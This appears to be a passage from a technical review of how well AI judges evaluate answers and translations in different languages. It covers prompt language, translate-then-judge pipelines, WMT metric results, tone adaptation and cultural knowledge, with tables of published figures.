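In a further experiment on 20 of the tasks, Mahmood and colleagues kept the requirements in Hindi or Arabic but gave GPT-4o its instructions in English. Approval fell from 42.8 to 23.2 percent in Hindi but barely changed in Arabic (23.7 to 24.1 percent). The researchers conclude that translating the requirements alone isn't always enough and that Hindi instructions made the judging more stable. But they had no human verdicts to compare against, so the lower Hindi figure could be the more accurate one.

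### Explanations and detailed rubrics

A developer can also change what the prompt asks for without changing its language. Fu and Liu tested this on GPT-4o, with instructions in English as in their main test. They used either a general rubric or a specific one with detailed rules for each grade, and asked for the grade alone or with an explanation. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for the grades across languages.

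| Rubric | Output | Reading questions | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Grade only | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| General | Grade and explanation | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Specific | Grade only | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Specific | Grade and explanation | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Asking for an explanation raised consistency in all four comparisons, but only one gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was more than slight. The specific rubric lowered consistency on the reading questions and made almost no difference on translations. Fu and Liu suggest that GPT-4o could already grade such common tasks without it. This wouldn't apply to the level of politeness in a Japanese reply, where a detailed line in the rubric may cover something the judge would otherwise miss.

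Longer reasoning also probably helps less than it has appeared to. Mehrabi and colleagues found that scores varied least between languages with chain-of-thought, by 3.6 percent on average, compared with 13.5 percent with the zero-shot prompt. But they didn't use chain-of-thought on translations, where scores varied the most. On summaries alone, scores varied by 2.1 percent with chain-of-thought and 3.1 percent with the zero-shot prompt.

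None of these experiments changed the language of the judge's reasoning while keeping the instructions and rubric fixed, so they provide no good evidence on whether a judge should explain its verdict on a Swahili answer in Swahili or in English.

More consistent scores aren't necessarily closer to human judgment. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. It used judge prompts translated by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Asking for an explanation before each verdict did not reliably improve agreement with the human raters. When explanations were required, all 12 judges agreed less with the raters if they assessed each criterion in a separate request than if they assessed all five together. The study also found that a judge's explanation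 can support its verdict well even when the human raters preferred the other answer.

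## Should answers be translated into English before they are judged?

Most judges do better in English than in other languages, so a developer may prefer to machine-translate a Swahili answer and have the judge assess the English version. This method is called translate-then-judge. The alternative is native judging, where the judge reads the original Swahili answer.

The translator may change the answer, so the judge assesses something the model never wrote. Even when the translation is faithful, the judge may misread it or mark the answer down for the translator's awkward English. Judging the original answer avoids the translator's mistakes but depends on how well the judge reads Swahili.

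### What translation repairs, erases and invents

Modern translation systems usually produce fluent English even when the original is faulty. The examples below are invented.

| Feature of the original | Example | English translation | What the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | *Kitabu yangu iko mezani* (standard Swahili: *kitabu changu kiko mezani*) | My book is on the table. | The mistake is gone |
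| Wrong level of politeness | *Kannst du kurz warten?* (German, familiar form, to a customer) | Can you wait a moment? | The familiar form is gone |
| Dialect | *ʿāyiz arūḥ* (Egyptian Arabic, in a formal letter) | I want to go. | The text looks like standard Arabic would |
| Mixed languages | *Meeting kal subah hai* (Hindi and English) | The meeting is tomorrow morning. | The mixture is gone |
| Wrong language | An English reply to a Swahili question | The same English reply | The user may not be able to read it |
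| Gender left open | *Daktari alisema atakuja* (Swahili) | The doctor said he would come. | "He" is the translator's addition |

Losing the grammar mistake in translation does no harm if the judge only has to check where the book is, but the added "he" could matter a great deal if the judge is checking for gender stereotypes.

Replies in the wrong language can be common. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), only 61.4 percent of the sampled replies were in the language the prompt requested. When the prompt asked for English, the figure was 34 percent. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 81.5 percent of the replies in the requested language, 74.3 percent of those in another language and 70.2 percent of those that mixed languages.

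A developer can catch this fault by checking the language of the original answer separately. *Translate-R1* (2026), a method for training models to use a translation tool, does this in its instruction-following tasks. The judge, Qwen3.5-122B, classifies each response as being in English, mixed or in the target language, and an English response gets no reward however good its content.

Translation can also reverse a sentence's meaning. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate English scenarios into seven languages. In one scenario, the government argues that surveillance in a hurricane shelter "deters criminal activity". The published Romanian version uses *determină*, which means that the surveillance causes crime. The Chinese version says that the hurricane left much of the country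 without *quánlì*, or political power, instead of electricity. These translations were from English, but a judge that reads only a translation into English would also have difficulty noticing such a mistake.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialects, mixed languages and languages with complex word forms as especially prone to shifts in meaning. It also warns that translation can add or hide toxic content.

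### How many bad translations can the method tolerate?

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 85 percent of the time in English and 72 percent of the time in Swahili. Suppose also that translation errors corrupt a share *c* of the comparisons so badly that the judge can only guess, and is right half the time. (All these figures are illustrative.) Its accuracy on the translations is then:

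0.85 × (1 − c) + 0.50 × c = 0.85 − 0.35c

Translation stops helping when this falls to 0.72:

c = (0.85 − 0.72) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.37

So translation helps as long as it corrupts fewer than about 37 percent of the comparisons. That limit is much lower for a judge that reads the original language better. The table shows the results of the same formula for the accuracies measured in *BabelJudge* (Swahili), Judge-LS (Chinese) and MM-JudgeBench (Kazakh).

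| Judge and language | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in the other language | Break-even share of corrupted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 81.5% | 66.0% | 49% |
| Illustrative judge | 85% | 72% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Chinese | 78.8% | 72.8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Chinese | 90.5% | 87.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5, Kazakh | 81.7% | 80.6% | 3% |

With GPT-5 in Kazakh, translation would be a bad choice if it corrupted even one comparison in 25. The Chinese and Kazakh test items were machine translations, which may have lowered the judges' accuracy in those languages. If so, the true break-even points are even lower.

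Misleading translations do more damage than confusing ones. If a corrupted translation tends to make the worse answer look better, so that the judge in this example is right only 30 percent of the time, the break-even share drops from 37 to 24 percent.

### Fluency and tone

The calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on a faithful translation as on text written in English. This is reasonable for facts, because an answer that names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital is still wrong in English. But when the judge has to assess fluency or tone, even a perfect translation replaces the wording it needs to assess. Translation then effectively corrupts every comparison, so *c* is 1 and the judge's accuracy is 50 percent. In that case, native judging is the better choice if its accuracy is above 50 percent.

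*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) used back-translation to compare the accuracy of translations from English into Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. The Kanuri sentences were translated back into English, and a native English speaker chose the English version closest in meaning to the original. The researchers expected this step to remove any differences in fluency between the Kanuri sentences, leaving mainly differences in meaning.

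Mehrabi and colleagues tested a translate-then-evaluate prompt in a case where wording does count, since their rubric for translations covered fluency and terminology as well as meaning. The table adds this prompt to the earlier comparison with human scores for African languages (rank correlations, averaged over the four judges). It also shows how much the judges' average scores for translations varied between languages.

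| Prompt | Correlation with human scores | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Role (English) | 0.402 | 12.9% |
| Cross-lingual (English) | 0.366 | 12.4% |
| Monolingual | 0.361 | 13.2% |
| Translate-then-evaluate | 0.273 | 8.6% |

Translate-then-evaluate gave the most uniform scores and the lowest agreement with people. The uniformity is not an advantage, because the machine translations probably differed in quality between languages, and a good judge's scores should reflect that. The one exception was Aya Expanse, which agreed with people slightly more with translate-then-evaluate (0.244) than with the monolingual prompt (0.219).

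However, this is a weak test of translation as a remedy because the judge did the translating itself. It was prompted to translate the answer "mentally", state its understanding in English and grade on that basis. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly also translates it poorly, so it gains little from this, whereas a good separate translation system could make up for its weakness.

### Judging the same answers both ways

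Samway and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They asked 11 models, in English and seven other languages, about government actions that limit a human right. They translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 rated each answer on a five-point scale from strong rejection of the action to strong endorsement. To check whether translation affected the scores, they had another judge, Gemma 3 27B, score answers both in translation and in the original language, using the same rubric.

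The two sets of scores had similar distributions for most combinations of model and language. The exception was Zulu, where judging in English moved the scores toward endorsement of limits on rights and toward the ends of the scale.

Samway and colleagues suggest that information was lost in translating the Zulu answers. Their test of the scenarios supports this. They translated each scenario back into English and measured how close it was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.81 for Zulu and 0.92 to 0.96 for the other languages. But Gemma may also read Zulu poorly and choose middling scores when it is unsure, which would make the scores on translations look more extreme by comparison. The study has no ratings by Zulu speakers, which would be needed to show which set of scores is more accurate.

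The close agreement elsewhere is somewhat reassuring, but similar distributions can hide changes to individual answers if increases and decreases cancel out. The similarity scores can also miss serious mistakes. Romanian averaged 0.94 even though surveillance causes crime in one of its scenarios.

A main finding of the study is that models endorse limits on rights most readily in Chinese and Hindi. Translation probably didn't cause this result, since Gemma scored answers in these languages similarly with and without it. The smaller rise in endorsement in Zulu is less certain.

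*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) used the same pipeline with much less checking. They asked five models 500 questions about ethics, law and safety in six languages, translated the non-English answers into English and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. To check for translation bias, they compared the grades of a random sample of non-English answers with the grades of their English counterparts, and found that every pair was within 1. They don't report the size of the sample. The judge was told to give only grades of 1, 3 or 5, so either every pair matched exactly or "within 1" means within one step, which is two points, or half the scale.

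Basu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Qwen 3 check that sample translations kept their meaning, but they collected no human ratings. Surprisingly, on questions designed to trick a model into giving harmful advice, the tested models scored higher in the low-resource languages, Hindi and Swahili, than in the high-resource ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to harmful words and refused to answer. Translation errors that the check missed could also have contributed, because harmful advice may look harmless when garbled.

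### Does translation help most where judges are weakest?

A good translation helps most when the judge is poor at the original language, such as Yoruba, but translators also tend to be worse in languages with little data. Translating an answer can therefore make the judgment more or less reliable.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this on ten toxicity benchmarks in 17 languages, comparing classifiers (models trained to assign labels such as "toxic") on original and translated text. Translation helped more in languages with more data and better translation systems. This fits the break-even calculation if the number of corrupted translations rises faster than the classifier's accuracy falls.

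The study also compared an AI judge with a traditional classifier run on translated text. The classifier consistently did better in lower-resource languages, and the judge had only a limited advantage in some higher-resource ones. A developer filtering toxic comments in a low-resource language may therefore do better with translation and a traditional classifier. The comparison doesn't show whether translation would help the AI judge, because the two approaches use different models to make the decision.

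Translation worked less well in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), which compared several ways of scoring answers for use in training. The researchers found that scores for answers translated into English were unreliable, and they suspect that translation had distorted the answers. The languages included Spanish, Russian, German and French, which all have plenty of data, so there was little to gain from translation.

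These scores are also unusually sensitive to wording. An implicit reward compares the probability that a trained model gives to the exact text of an answer with the probability that an earlier version of the model gives to it, so a harmless change of phrase can alter the score. The test measured accuracy against GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language, so it doesn't show how well any of the methods match human preferences.

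### Evidence from solving tasks

Researchers have tested translation more thoroughly on models that solve tasks than on models that judge answers. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions in 24 languages, either in the original language or translated into English. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for two models from 2023. The first column of scores shows how the models did when they read the original question and reasoned in English.

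| Model and languages | Original question | Translated with NLLB | Translated with Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, high-resource | 59.6 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3.5, low-resource | 49.6 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, high-resource | 51.3 | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, low-resource | 36.5 | 48.3 | 54.4 |

Google Translate helped both models, especially in low-resource languages. The weaker translator, NLLB, helped only in the low-resource ones.

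These gains may be larger than a user would see in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that many such benchmarks were translated from English. Translating a question back into English can bring it close to the original, which isn't possible for a question first written in Swahili. Testing translate-then-judge on translated answers would have the same flaw.

Translation was less dependable on language and social science questions from school exams, which often require cultural knowledge. It still helped Llama 2 in every language, apparently because the model handled the other languages so poorly. Results for GPT-3.5 were mixed. Yi-34B (2023) and Qwen1.5-72B (2024), which are both strong in Chinese, did worse on the Chinese questions after translation.

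In one exam question, students complete a Swahili saying that contrasts an open hand, which stands for generosity, with something that stands for *inda*, or spite. The English translation replaces spite with "kindness", which removes the contrast. It also turns one of the options, *joka la mdimu* (literally "snake of the lime tree"), into "long dragon". A judge that saw only the English could hardly tell whether a model had completed the saying correctly.

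Liu and colleagues also tested real requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. They translated each request into English and translated the reply back into the user's language, then had GPT-4o score both that reply and one produced without translation. For GPT-3.5's replies in Chinese, the direct reply won 45 percent of the time and the translated one 25 percent. In Vietnamese, the direct reply won 17 percent of the time and the translated one 41 percent. These results may partly reflect how translated wording affects GPT-4o's scores.

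Translation results from problem-solving tasks apply only partly to judging. A model can often solve a mathematics problem despite a garbled word in the question. But a judge has to find faults in the text, so it may mark an answer down for an error introduced in translation.

### When to translate

Whether to translate depends on what the judge is assessing and how well the judge and the translator handle the language. The table gives a rule that fits the evidence so far.

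| What the judge assesses | Judge reads the language nearly as well as English | Judge reads it poorly, but translations are good | Judge and translations are both poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, calculations, simple instructions | Judge the original | Judge the translation | Ask native speakers |
| Grammar, fluency, politeness, dialect | Judge the original | Ask native speakers | Ask native speakers |
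| Proverbs, humor, local customs | Judge the original, with spot checks by native speakers | Ask native speakers | Ask native speakers |
| Toxic or harmful content | Judge the original | Judge both versions and have a person review disagreements | Ask native speakers |

Whatever the criterion, the developer should check the language of the reply on the original text.

Whether translation helps can depend on the judge as well as the language. On exam questions, GPT-6.1's verdicts hardly changed in any of the 23 languages tested, so translation could add little except mistakes. The cheaper Jev was much less consistent with its English verdicts in Yoruba, so translation might help there if the translator is good enough. To check the translator, a developer can ask a bilingual reader to compare a sample of translated answers with the originals and count how often the translation changes which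 answer is better.

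## How well do language models judge translations?

Researchers have tested AI judges more thoroughly on translation than on any other task. Every year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has people rate the output of many translation systems and checks how closely automatic scores match their ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems per pair. The raters range from formulas that count matching letters to general models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

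### Scoring a translation by its errors

One way to rate a translation is to add up its mistakes. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a human rater marks each error, names its type (such as grammar or punctuation) and classes it as minor or major. A minor error generally adds 1 penalty point and a major one adds 5. In this invented example, the German source is *Die Praxis ist am Dienstag geschlossen. Bitte rufen Sie am Mittwoch an* ("The practice is closed on Tuesday. Please call on Wednesday"). The translation to be scored is "The practice is closed on Thursday. Please to call at Wednesday."

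| Marked text | Problem | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The source has Tuesday | Major | −5 |
| to call | Grammar | Minor | −1 |
| at | Wrong preposition | Minor | −1 |
| Total | | | −7 |

A translation that had the right day but eight small errors would score −8, worse than this one, even though only this one could send a patient to a closed clinic.

In 2025, WMT used a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Raters still mark minor and major errors but don't classify them by type. They then rate the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

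### Ranking systems and comparing single passages

WMT tests automatic raters at two levels. At the system level, a rater has to rank translation systems correctly. At the segment level, it has to compare translations of the same passage, which in 2025 was usually about a paragraph long.

A judge can be good at ranking translation systems but poor at comparing individual passages, as GPT-4 is in Marathi, because random errors average out over many passages. Suppose system A deserves 80 points on every passage and system B deserves 75, but the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28 points, which is much more than the true difference of 5. On a single passage, the judge scores A higher only 57 percent of the time. Over 100 passages, the standard deviation of the average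 difference falls to 2.8 points, and the judge ranks A first 96 percent of the time.

A judge can also be better at scoring single passages than at ranking systems. *TQLite* (2026) tested several models on WMT data from 2022. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than GPT-4 on single passages translated from Chinese into English, but it was less accurate than other models at ranking systems. A judge could produce this pattern by repeatedly overrating the same system, as GPT-4 did with Gemma in Telugu.

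### From matching letters to prompting a model

The oldest automatic metrics compare a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts the word sequences the two share, and chrF counts the character sequences. Both give lower scores to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare numerical representations of the words instead, so a synonym can count as a match.

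Trained metrics learn from earlier human ratings. COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and predicts a score from them. Its developers trained it mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without the reference. Google's 2025 entry, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), starts from the language model Gemma 3 12B. Google trained it first on overall quality scores, then on a mixture of those scores and MQM scores.

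Prompted judges need no such training. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, which asks a language model to score a translation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) credits it with showing that prompted models could judge translations well, even without a reference. A follow-up, GEMBA-MQM, had the model mark errors in the style of MQM. Fernandes and colleagues also studied detailed error marking that year and, as Mehrabi and colleagues note, tested prompts on several sizes of Google's PaLM-2. Such judges list each error with its severity, like the human rater of the clinic notice, so a bilingual reader can check why a score is low.

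The models in these 2023 experiments are long out of date, but marking errors is still hard for language models. Every team in the error-marking part of WMT 2025 used one, and Lavie and colleagues found that the entries were much worse than human raters at locating errors and grading their severity.

### Prompted judges and trained metrics in 2025

The next table gives results for the 14 language pairs with references. The system column measures how well a rater's conclusions about each pair of systems, and the certainty of those conclusions, match the human ones. The passage column shows how often the rater agrees with the human ratings when comparing two translations of a passage, counting ties.

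| Rater | How it works | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | Prompted, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | Prompted, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
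| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Prompted judges were best at ranking translation systems, but YiSi-1 and chrF, which are much simpler, did best on single passages. On passages, GPT-4.1 did no better than Sentinel-cand, a baseline that doesn't use the source text and so can't detect errors such as "Tuesday" being translated as "Thursday".

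Ties may explain part of this weakness. Another baseline saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. It agreed with the human ratings 19 percent of the time, which suggests that people rated about a fifth of the pairs of translations as equal. A judge that gives most translations 85 or 90 points would produce far more ties, and most of them would count as mistakes. Lavie and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and also point to the longer and harder passages in the 2025 test.

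The weakness is much smaller in judges with more elaborate methods. GEMBA-v2, using a smaller model than GPT-4.1, reached 0.533 on passages. TASER-Ref came within 0.01 of YiSi-1 and had the best average over the two levels of any rater in the test.

Trained metrics were at a particular disadvantage in ranking systems because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET. Those systems then get better scores than their translations deserve. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840, which halved the gap between them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their own automatic ranking could be similarly biased toward systems that produce several translations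 and use a metric to choose among them.

### What changed in 2026

A year later, prompted judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints some of the official 2026 WMT results, averaged over eight language pairs.

| Rater | How it works | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted, no reference | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted, no reference | 0.920 | 0.735 |
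| chrF | Shared characters with reference | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | Language model, no reference | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained | 0.822 | 0.540 |

The passage figures can't be compared with those for 2025 because WMT changed the measure. It now correlates the differences between scores, so the size of a difference counts as well as its direction. A judge that gives two similar translations the same score is probably penalized less than before. The references also changed. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while the new ones come from corrected machine translations or are synthetic, according to the task description for WMT26 (2026). This could affect chrF and COMET-22 but not a judge that works without references.

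Better models probably explain part of the improvement. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, still scored below chrF at both levels, contrary to the Hunyuan team's remark that all the raters based on language models clearly beat the conventional metrics. The AI company Cohere provides some further evidence in *North Small Translate* (2026), using a measure like the one WMT used in 2025. Cohere reports that prompted judges clearly beat xCOMET and a version of BLEU at comparing single passages, when tested against its own human ratings of 24,000 passages in ten languages.

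The Hunyuan team's table omits MetricX, so it doesn't show how far the strongest trained metrics trail. Judges may not have to be the largest models, based on the subtitle of the official findings, which the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

### Translations in the wrong language

Averages hide some basic failures. In 2025, some translation systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Lavie and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could identify the translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table shows their results as F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of these translations that a rater flagged with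 the share of its flags that were correct.

| Translation into | Second human rater | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | COMET-22 | Baseline that sees only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 77 | 84 | 79 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 74 | 42 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 30 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 49 | 54 | 44 | 26 |

In Egyptian Arabic, so many translations were bad that a rater could score about 76, the baseline's result, by flagging every one. Claude 4's 77 is barely better, while a second human rater caught nearly all the bad translations. In Serbian and Bhojpuri, the judges detected many of the failures, though fewer than the human rater. In Icelandic, where the wrong language wasn't the main problem, both judges did slightly better than the human. A few lines of code can catch the Serbian mistake without a judge by telling Latin letters from Cyrillic ones, but telling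 Egyptian from standard Arabic is harder.

### Which languages cause trouble?

The 2025 results also suggest that small judges depend more on the language than large ones do. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first, which included translations into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic, people rated the reference above every system's translation. In the second, which consisted of translations into Russian, Chinese and German, the reference ranked well down the list. As expected, chrF and similar metrics did worse with the weak references, by about 0.15 at the system level.

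Small prompted judges, by contrast, did better on the pairs with weak references, Llama 3.1 8B by 0.20 and Qwen2.5-7B by 0.18. The quality of a reference can't help a judge that never sees it, although Lavie and colleagues expected such gains from judges that don't use one. The gains more likely arose because these small models read Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. GPT-4.1's result differed by only 0.03 between the groups.

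WMT had no reference translations for two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. On average across these pairs, GEMBA-v2 was the best at ranking systems, scoring 0.764 against 0.583 for MetricX-25, but the two scored about the same on single passages (0.512 and 0.514). Because the scores are averages, it is hard to tell how well either metric judges Italian or Maasai alone.

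For African languages, a better source is SSA-MTE, the set of human-scored translations that Mehrabi and colleagues used to compare prompts. It has between 848 and 1,503 translations for each language. Even with the best prompt, the judges' average correlation with the human scores was only about 0.40.

The 0.40 correlation may overstate the judges' ability, because it pools all the languages. If translations into Swahili are mostly good and translations into another language mostly bad, a judge can reach a positive correlation just by scoring Swahili higher, even if it can't tell good Swahili translations from bad ones. Language accounted for 32.5 percent of the variation in the judges' scores across all the translation data, but only 3 percent when SSA-MTE is excluded. Part of that difference arises because the remaining translations were human-written references, nearly all of which deserve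 high scores. Separate correlations for each language would show how much of the 0.40 reflects an ability to judge individual translations.

Scores can also be higher in one language than another for translations of the same quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) created artificial translations of controlled quality and found this bias in tests of nine metrics. As a result, a system's average score over several languages didn't reliably match human judgment. WMT's rankings don't reveal this bias because they compare translations only within a language pair, where the bias cancels out.

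### Do judges match human raters?

The Hunyuan team compared its own judging method, TransRubric, with ten annotators who had majored in English. TransRubric has language models use a rubric to list a translation's errors and then score it from 0 to 100. The test covered 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9 percent of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7 percent, though three of them did better than TransRubric.

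Both figures are close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. The margin of error on 651 comparisons is nearly 4 points, so TransRubric's fourth place among the 11 raters means little. The gold labels came from the annotators' own scores, which experts had revised and averaged. The team points out that this may have favored the annotators.

The team also claims that TransRubric is far more consistent than people. The ten annotators' scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average, compared with 3.3 points for ten runs of TransRubric. But this compares ten different people with one method repeated ten times. A fair test would have one person rate each translation repeatedly, or use ten different AI judges.

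A high correlation with human ratings doesn't prove that a model judges translations well, because the correlation depends on which translations are rated. It will be higher for a mixture of excellent and terrible translations than for a set of nearly equal ones. A model can also agree well with people overall and still miss a whole class of mistakes, such as using the wrong variety of Arabic.

### Translations for a particular reader

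A translation can keep the meaning and still be wrong for its reader. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) studied translations with instructions about audience and tone. When the model was told that "I am glad that you agree" was a sarcastic message between two friends, it used the familiar French *tu* and a lighter tone, instead of the stiff sentence with the formal *vous* that it produced without the instruction. WMT has also added instructions on how to translate a text, as Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task*.

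Native speakers of five languages rated 160 translations each, on two scales from 0 to 100. One scale measured how well the translation kept the original meaning. The other, which Merx and colleagues call adaptedness, measured how well it suited the purpose in the instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated the same translations. The table gives the correlations between Gemini's ratings and the native speakers' ratings.

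| Language | Gemini 3 Flash, meaning | Gemini 3 Flash, adaptedness | xCOMET, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.562 |
| Indonesian | 0.867 | 0.748 | 0.270 |
| Ukrainian | 0.803 | 0.570 | 0.613 |
| Javanese | 0.736 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Khmer | 0.731 | 0.535 | 0.513 |

Gemini 3 Flash followed the native speakers' ratings of meaning closely in French and Indonesian and fairly well in the other three languages. It beat xCOMET in all five languages. In every language, it was worse at judging whether the tone suited the reader than at judging meaning. The drop was largest in Ukrainian, which has far more text available than Javanese, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain it. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better on meaning and slightly worse on tone.

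The human ratings for meaning and adaptedness were usually close, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12 percent of all translations and 21 percent of those in conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". A developer who checked a judge only on meaning would overestimate how well it handles such cases.

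Merx and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Flash agrees with people on meaning at least as well as human raters using ESA agreed with one another in earlier research, where the correlation was 0.48. But those raters scored different translations, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash agrees with native speakers better than they agree with one another.

### When the translator and the judge are related

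Since judges tend to favor predictable text, a judge may score translations higher when they come from its own model or from others by the same developer. Related models may also misread the same things. If a model translates an idiom literally, a judge built on the same model may read the idiom literally too and miss the error.

In the study by Merx and colleagues, most of the translations came from Google's Gemma models, and Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, drafted the instructions and judged the results. This probably matters little for their main finding, that instructions improve translations, because they compared each Gemma model's translations with and without instructions. A person also revised the instructions, and the main results held for translations by Qwen3.5, which comes from another developer. Using the same judge to rank Gemma against Qwen would be riskier.

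The Hunyuan team's results show how much a ranking can depend on the judge. The main TransRubric scores average the verdicts of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. The team also scored the translations with a GEMBA prompt and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These are the overall scores of the five leading models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Translation model | TransRubric (DeepSeek and Qwen as judges) | GEMBA (OpenAI model as judge) |
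|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 (1) | 82.68 (4) |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 (2) | 82.77 (3) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.08 (3) | 82.96 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 (4) | 83.25 (1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 (5) | 82.56 (5) |

With TransRubric, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly grades its own translations and ranks clearly first. GEMBA reverses the order of the top four, but its scores for them are less than a point apart. Self-preference could explain DeepSeek's lead, but so could the difference between the two prompts. Qwen3.8-Max comes fifth with both methods, even though a related model is one of the judges. Separate scores from the two TransRubric judges would help tell these explanations apart.

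Self-grading isn't always the main reason a judge performs poorly. UvA-MT, a 2025 WMT entry, scored translations by the probability its own model assigned them, and the same model also competed as a translation system. UvA-MT's system-level result, 0.466, was the lowest among the entries that covered all 14 language pairs. But it fell to 0.374 when Lavie and colleagues limited the comparison to a set of mostly general language models and public translation services, which probably excluded UvA-MT's own translations.

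### Judging without a source text

A judge can check a translation against the source text. It can find the mistake in the clinic notice by comparing *Dienstag* with "Thursday", without knowing anything about the clinic. If a patient asks a chatbot which day the clinic is closed, a judge can't check the answer unless the prompt includes the opening hours. The source also shows what a translation has left out, whereas a judge grading medical advice has to work out what a complete answer would contain.

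Good results on translations are therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade open-ended answers. The WMT25 instruction task by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) is a closer test of that. Bad results are more likely to carry over. For example, a judge that can't tell Egyptian from standard Arabic in a translation will probably miss the difference in a chatbot's reply too.

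## Can judges assess answers that depend on local knowledge?

Whether some answers are right depends on how people live in a particular place, and a judge can read the language well without knowing the place. Cultures also differ on questions with no single right answer, which raises the separate problem of whose judgment should count. But people from the same place largely agree on many things, such as what local bakeries sell or which scent suggests a funeral.

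*JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI-written text, tested an AI judge on an answer claiming that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge compared the answer with a documented custom, that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, and passed it because it decided the answer reflected that custom. Korean readers marked the claim as wrong because Korean desserts of this kind don't exist, which the judge couldn't learn from the fact about garlic bread.

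In 2024, Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with Indian raters less on local culture than on health and finance. Much newer judges still have more trouble with culture.

### Errors marked phrase by phrase

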